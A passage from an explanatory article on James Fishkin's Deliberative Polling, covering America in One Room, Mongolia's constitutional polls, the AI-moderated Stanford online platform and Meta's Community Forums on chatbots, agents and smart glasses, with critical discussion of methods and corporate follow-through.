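Republicans moved furthest on immigration, where the share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats moved furthest on expensive economic programmes, and their support for the newborns' bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal. "Depolarization" in this study means that the distance between the parties shrank, not necessarily that both became more moderate. On the return of undocumented immigrants, for example, Democrats moved away from the middle, but Republicans moved toward them by much more.

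Many political scientists would have predicted the reverse, since partisans tend to accept arguments for their own side and look for flaws in the rest. Fishkin and his colleagues suggest that people reason this way when they are defending their side, and more carefully when they expect to explain their views to strangers. They also suspect that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's case.

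People's feelings about the other party also improved. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely moved. The Republicans with the most extreme opinions warmed the most, by 24 points, but there were only ten of them, and their rating had started at 5, so it had little room to fall.

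The researchers surveyed both groups three more times in late 2020, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*. Fishkin summarised the results for Salon, citing a second article in the *American Political Science Review*. The participants had followed the presidential campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about it and felt more strongly that their opinions were worth hearing. Their votes also matched their views on the issues. In a survey shortly before the election, they were about 15 percentage points more likely than the control group to support Joe Biden.

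Support for a higher minimum wage and the newborns' bond fell, so this is not clear evidence that the weekend favoured Democrats, though the shifts on immigration would fit that suspicion.

The agreement between the parties did not last as well as the interest in politics. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some effects faded. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching guide to the experiment, includes a question for students about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views." Fishkin told Salon that the experience has "a lasting effect even a year later," which was true of voting and engagement but not of many of the changes in policy views. One possible reason is that the briefing materials described each proposal without linking it to a party or candidate, and the 2020 campaign would have restored those links.

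### Mongolia

America in One Room had no official role in any decision, but a 2017 Mongolian statute requires the method for constitutional amendments. Parliament may not consider an amendment until a random sample of voters has deliberated on it. Members of the public suggest amendments, an advisory committee vets them, and the sample evaluates the proposals. Parliament can then pass an amendment by a two-thirds vote or send it to a referendum.

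For the first of these polls, the National Statistical Office selected nearly 700 citizens to consider 18 proposals. Fishkin's essay dates the poll to April 2017, while CDDRL gives 2019, the year the essay was published. The earlier date is more likely because the essay began as a talk in April 2018.

Support for adding a second chamber of parliament fell from 61% to 30%, and only a third of participants ended up in favour of letting parliament and other officials choose the president. Members of the main parties had backed both ideas. More than 80% of participants supported measures to protect judges and civil servants from political interference. One measure was to name the key ministries in the constitution, because a new government could rename a ministry, declare that the old one no longer existed and dismiss its staff. Parliament later passed amendments based on the poll.

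A second poll brought more than 700 people to the parliament building. According to Fishkin, they were tired of deadlock between the two big parties and supported adding members elected by proportional representation, which gives smaller parties a better chance. Citizens rarely ask to pay for more politicians, so an ordinary poll probably wouldn't have predicted this. Parliament agreed by a two-thirds vote, and more third parties won seats at the next election.

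Mongolia is the strongest case of official use, because the law requires the poll and parliament has twice changed the constitution after one. But parliament can still reject what the participants want. The lab also has close ties to the people in charge. Its website lists Gombojavyn Zandanshatar as a senior adviser and describes him as speaker of the Mongolian parliament and co-chair of the Deliberative Polling advisory committee.

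Fishkin considers it an advantage that Mongolia can amend its constitution without a referendum, because he thinks campaigners can easily manipulate referendums. Lafont's objection applies here too, since a referendum would at least have let every voter accept or reject the new rules.

### The will of the people

In *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025), Fishkin asks what it would take for a government to follow the will of the people. According to Salon, he sets out four criteria. The process must include everyone as an equal, offer a meaningful choice, involve deliberation that has consequences, and influence policy. An election with only one serious candidate offers no meaningful choice. A referendum can include everyone, offer a meaningful choice and decide policy, but still fail on deliberation if most voters have heard only slogans. Mongolia's procedure comes closer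 to meeting all four criteria than America in One Room did, if an equal chance of selection counts as inclusion, which Lafont would dispute.

The book's main claim, as Political Science Now's *Author Meets Critics* summarises it, is that deliberation could address extreme partisanship and the manipulation of public opinion if it were "sufficiently frequent and widespread." Opinion changes faded after America in One Room, which gives Fishkin a reason to ask for frequent deliberation but also makes his proposal more expensive. He would like schools to teach deliberation and governments to organise it before elections and referendums. He also wants deliberating citizens to write ballot measures. In California, he says, it costs $3 million or more to get a measure onto the ballot, so wealthy sponsors often decide what goes to a vote.

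Five scholars, including Lafont, discussed the book with Fishkin in the *Journal of Sortition* (Fishkin, Mansbridge and colleagues, 2026, *Review Symposium of James Fishkin's Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*). John Gastil called his essay "Deliberation Can't Cure Democracy, But Might Save It," and Jane Suiter's title ended with "But Who Sets the Question?" Her question matters for the criterion of meaningful choice because participants in a Deliberative Poll can't add their own proposals. Mongolia partly addresses this problem by taking suggestions from the public, though a committee still decides which ones the sample will see.

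## How did Fishkin's lab come to work on technology and AI?

Deliberative Polls are expensive partly because every group of ten or fifteen people needs a trained moderator. To avoid this expense, Fishkin's lab worked with Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team, led by Ashish Goel, to develop the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which uses AI to moderate small video discussions. The platform also made it practical to poll people in many countries at once, and Meta has used it since 2022 to consult the public about its products.

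### The automated moderator

The platform hosts video discussions among groups of about ten people. Members click a button to join a speaking queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. The software prompts silent members to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It takes the group through a list of proposals, with arguments for and against each. Before moving on, it asks members to vote on whether they have discussed the proposal enough and covered both sides. Near the end, it helps them choose two questions for a panel of experts. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), Fishkin, Valentin Bolotnyy and colleagues call the platform "AI-assisted" because the group, rather than the AI, makes these decisions.

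A reporter for the website Democracy Technologies watched several groups use it in October 2023. Many people didn't realise they could end their turn early, so the group often sat in silence until the 45 seconds ran out. Some kept their cameras off and never spoke, despite repeated prompts. A human moderator would probably have dealt with both problems.

Fishkin and his colleagues report that participants rate the platform at least as highly as they rate human moderators. These ratings show that people are comfortable with the platform, but not that they deliberate as well on it as they do with a human moderator. An experiment in Finland, which Fishkin helped run, is a better test because it compared the platform with human moderators online and face to face.

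### The climate poll

The platform's first large American trial was America in One Room: Climate and Energy, a project of the Helena Group Foundation and Fishkin's lab. In September 2021, 962 people deliberated in 104 small groups, with a control group of 661. It was then the largest Deliberative Poll.

Participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 propositions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more willing to build new nuclear plants. Most Republicans still disliked a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

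The parties moved closer together mainly because Republicans moved, which might suggest that the event favoured one side. Fishkin and his colleagues found that the people who became more worried about the climate, or more convinced that warming is dangerous and man-made, also changed their policy views most. They take this as a sign that people were responding to reasons, but slanted materials could also produce this pattern.

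In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, the researchers surveyed both groups again to see whether people who had deliberated were more likely to connect their views on climate with the party they wanted to control Congress. Among people who called climate their most important issue, participants were 10% more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who thought climate unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to want one than the control group. The two groups showed no such difference on crime, which nobody had discussed at the event.

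The researchers conclude that the weekend produced "deliberative voters," who vote according to considered views on the issues. This is an impressive result for an online event held a year earlier, but it has another possible explanation. Deliberation persuaded some people that climate matters, so those who still thought it unimportant afterward may have been unusually firm conservatives, and therefore different from control-group members who gave the same answer. The researchers adjusted for party and original climate views, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. They also had to rely on what people said they wanted, since they couldn't see how anyone voted.

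### Meta's first forums

Fishkin has also studied public opinion about AI without partnering with a technology company. In a poll that he wrote up with Sveinung Arnesen and others, participants considered whether governments should use AI to reallocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. According to the abstract on CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, they became more supportive as they learned more about each case.

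The public deliberations that Meta sponsors, called Community Forums, are much larger. The company began with a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, then worked with Fishkin's lab on a forum about bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds it was building. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in the metaverse forum.

In October 2023, Meta and the lab held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), which Fishkin co-wrote, treats the forum as four separate national polls. American support for letting a chatbot use a person's past conversations without telling them fell from 44% to 34%. Support for letting it use them if it told people and let them delete their history rose from 67% to 78%. The share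 of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every reply fell from 34% to 19%, and more preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at sign-up.

Chang and colleagues are too confident when they call the participants "highly representative" and apply the results to each country's whole population. The polling firm YouGov recruited from panels that people choose to join. Of about 16,300 people it interviewed, a third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited came. At those rates, only about one in eight of the people interviewed would have attended even if there had been no control group, compared with more than a third in Manchester in 1994. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the sample probably leaned toward people curious about the technology. YouGov weighted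 the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but that can't fully correct for curiosity.

A year later, Meta moved on to AI agents and to countries outside Europe and the Americas. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals, with 1,033 in the control group. Majorities valued transparency and consent, and people were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what they were doing. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% after it, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

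### Beyond Meta

The lab has also worked on questions that matter more to governments than to product teams. Its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* page lists a national poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information.

Another deliberation concerned Colorado's consumer AI act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, such as in hiring or housing, rather than chatbots. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use it. This deliberation is closer to Fishkin's older work because a legislature can act on the answers. But a sample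 of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado results can reveal only large majorities or large changes.

In November 2025 the lab held its first Industry-Wide Forum, on AI agents. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal joined first, followed by DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

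According to *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* page, people in both countries also didn't want an agent to infer their culture from their location or language.

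Siu said that more companies would join a second forum later in 2026. It does not appear to have taken place by early December, or at least neither the lab nor Meta seems to have announced results. The lab held a symposium on AI adoption in July, and its page for the event, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 forum.

### Glasses that watch

Meta also ran its own forum in November 2025 on AI wearables, especially glasses that can record what the wearer sees. It had 550 participants, again from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's (2026) report on the American part, published in June, covers 319 people.

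| Proposal (American participants) | In favour, before → after | Opposed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% |
| The user should control when the glasses process and record | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% |
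| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% |
| There should be no rules for using them in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% |

Some of these changes are less impressive than they look. Support for government control in public rose by seven points, mostly because fewer people had no opinion. Opposition hardly fell, and the average rating did not change significantly. The increased opposition to glasses that are always watching is more convincing, because the average rating fell too. The lab used its control group to show that the participants were typical at the start, but its American report doesn't give the control group's later answers. Without them, it is harder to rule out that news about the glasses, or simply answering the survey twice, changed participants' answers.

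Participants learned more about vocabulary than about how AI works. The share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate rose from 38% to 55%. Only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, about the same as before. One in five agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions," which is a lot for software that is supposed to be neutral. But more than 90% said it gave everyone a chance to take part.

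Indian and American participants differed mainly on the role of government. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, Indian participants slightly preferred that governments decide how people use the glasses in public, while Americans wanted individuals to decide.

### What Fishkin says about AI

Fishkin's public statements on AI are mostly about who should have a say in it. When the first chatbot results came out in 2024, he said they showed the public's considered judgments about what people should and should not be able to use AI for. He said of the Industry-Wide Forum that involving the public in shaping how agents behave means "we're not just building better technology — we're building trust." He also said public involvement would help the tools "align with societal values."

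Fishkin and his co-authors made a more ambitious claim about AI as a moderator in 2025, writing that "the prospect of mass automated deliberation is at hand." They suggest that random samples could set the agenda, and that much larger numbers of people could then deliberate online before a referendum or an election. This would be similar to holding Deliberation Day online, and turnout is still the difficulty. The people in the climate poll had agreed to take part, so the poll can't show how many others would give up a weekend to deliberate online with strangers.

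Fishkin doesn't seem to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk from AI or on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. His remark about societal values concerns what the public wants from agents, not whether engineers can make an agent do it.

Siu has placed more emphasis on how the forums change opinions of AI itself. After the 2023 forum, more participants in all four countries said AI had a positive impact. She said this shift, especially among people new to the technology, "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion." In the lab's wearables report, which has comparable figures for ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose in every sample, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 points in Turkey.

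People may have feared something they didn't understand. But an AI company benefits when people like AI more, so this finding needs an independent check more than the others do. Participants in the American wearables forum also became more positive, even though they learned little about how the systems work. The forums have not made up for the wider loss of enthusiasm. After deliberating, 47% of the Americans in that forum were positive about AI, fewer than the 50% who were positive before the 2023 forum began.

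The companies relate the forums to their own plans. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas," which she named as security, privacy and safeguards. Meta's Rob Sherman said technology serves people better when it is "grounded in their feedback and expectations."

### Do the companies listen?

Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics for the 2023 forum together with Stanford, and Meta chose the four countries. All 12 topics in the report's list of proposals concern how a chatbot should behave or what information it should use. None is about whether a company should release one, or who should pay if it does harm.

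Canning Malkin, who studied corporate deliberations with Nardine Alnemr in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024), thinks agenda-setting is a problem even when governments are the sponsors. She told Democracy Technologies that governments limit what citizens can propose before anyone has selected the experts and participants. The problem is worse with companies, because voters can't remove them.

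Meta also didn't commit in advance to any particular use of the 2023 results, and the Democracy Technologies reporter found that some participants weren't sure why Meta was consulting them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called doubts about the company's commitment "a fair question" and said the commitment was "very real."

Aviv Ovadya, who advocates this kind of deliberation and saw Meta's process from the inside, was more hopeful. He wrote about the metaverse forum for WIRED in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023). According to an extract in The Living Library, he considered the forum a valuable proof of concept for democratic governance across borders. He thought the process would have to be more open and give participants more power before anyone could call it truly democratic.

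So far Meta has named one product change. It says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who create public worlds on its Horizon platform. The change is small for a forum of 6,300 people, and nobody outside the company can check whether Meta would have made it anyway.

In April 2025 Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the forums' results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The lab would hold calls with past participants to tell them how Meta had responded, and Meta would support independent researchers studying the data. More than a year later, mute assist was still the only example on Meta's main page about the forums. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* page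 presents the results as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI," which the company already planned to build, and gives no example of a changed product. For the wearables forum, Meta says only that its product teams "receive briefings."

Meta is also selective about what it highlights. Its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* page reports that Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use the glasses in public, but omits that opposition to having no rules in public rose from 48% to 65%.

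Anyone can discover that omission because the lab published the full tables, and this is the best argument for the forums as they now work. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, gives a similar reason for publishing, which is that other companies, researchers and governments can use the results too. If Meta ever sells glasses that start recording on their own, its critics will be able to point out that 73% of the Americans it consulted were against them.

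Texas utilities have acted on Deliberative Polls before, but they answered to a state commission, and no regulator has a similar role in Meta's forums. The lab does have some contact with legislators. In December 2025 it helped the Hoover Institution and Pepperdine University hold a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI, and two of the fifty attendees were members of Congress.
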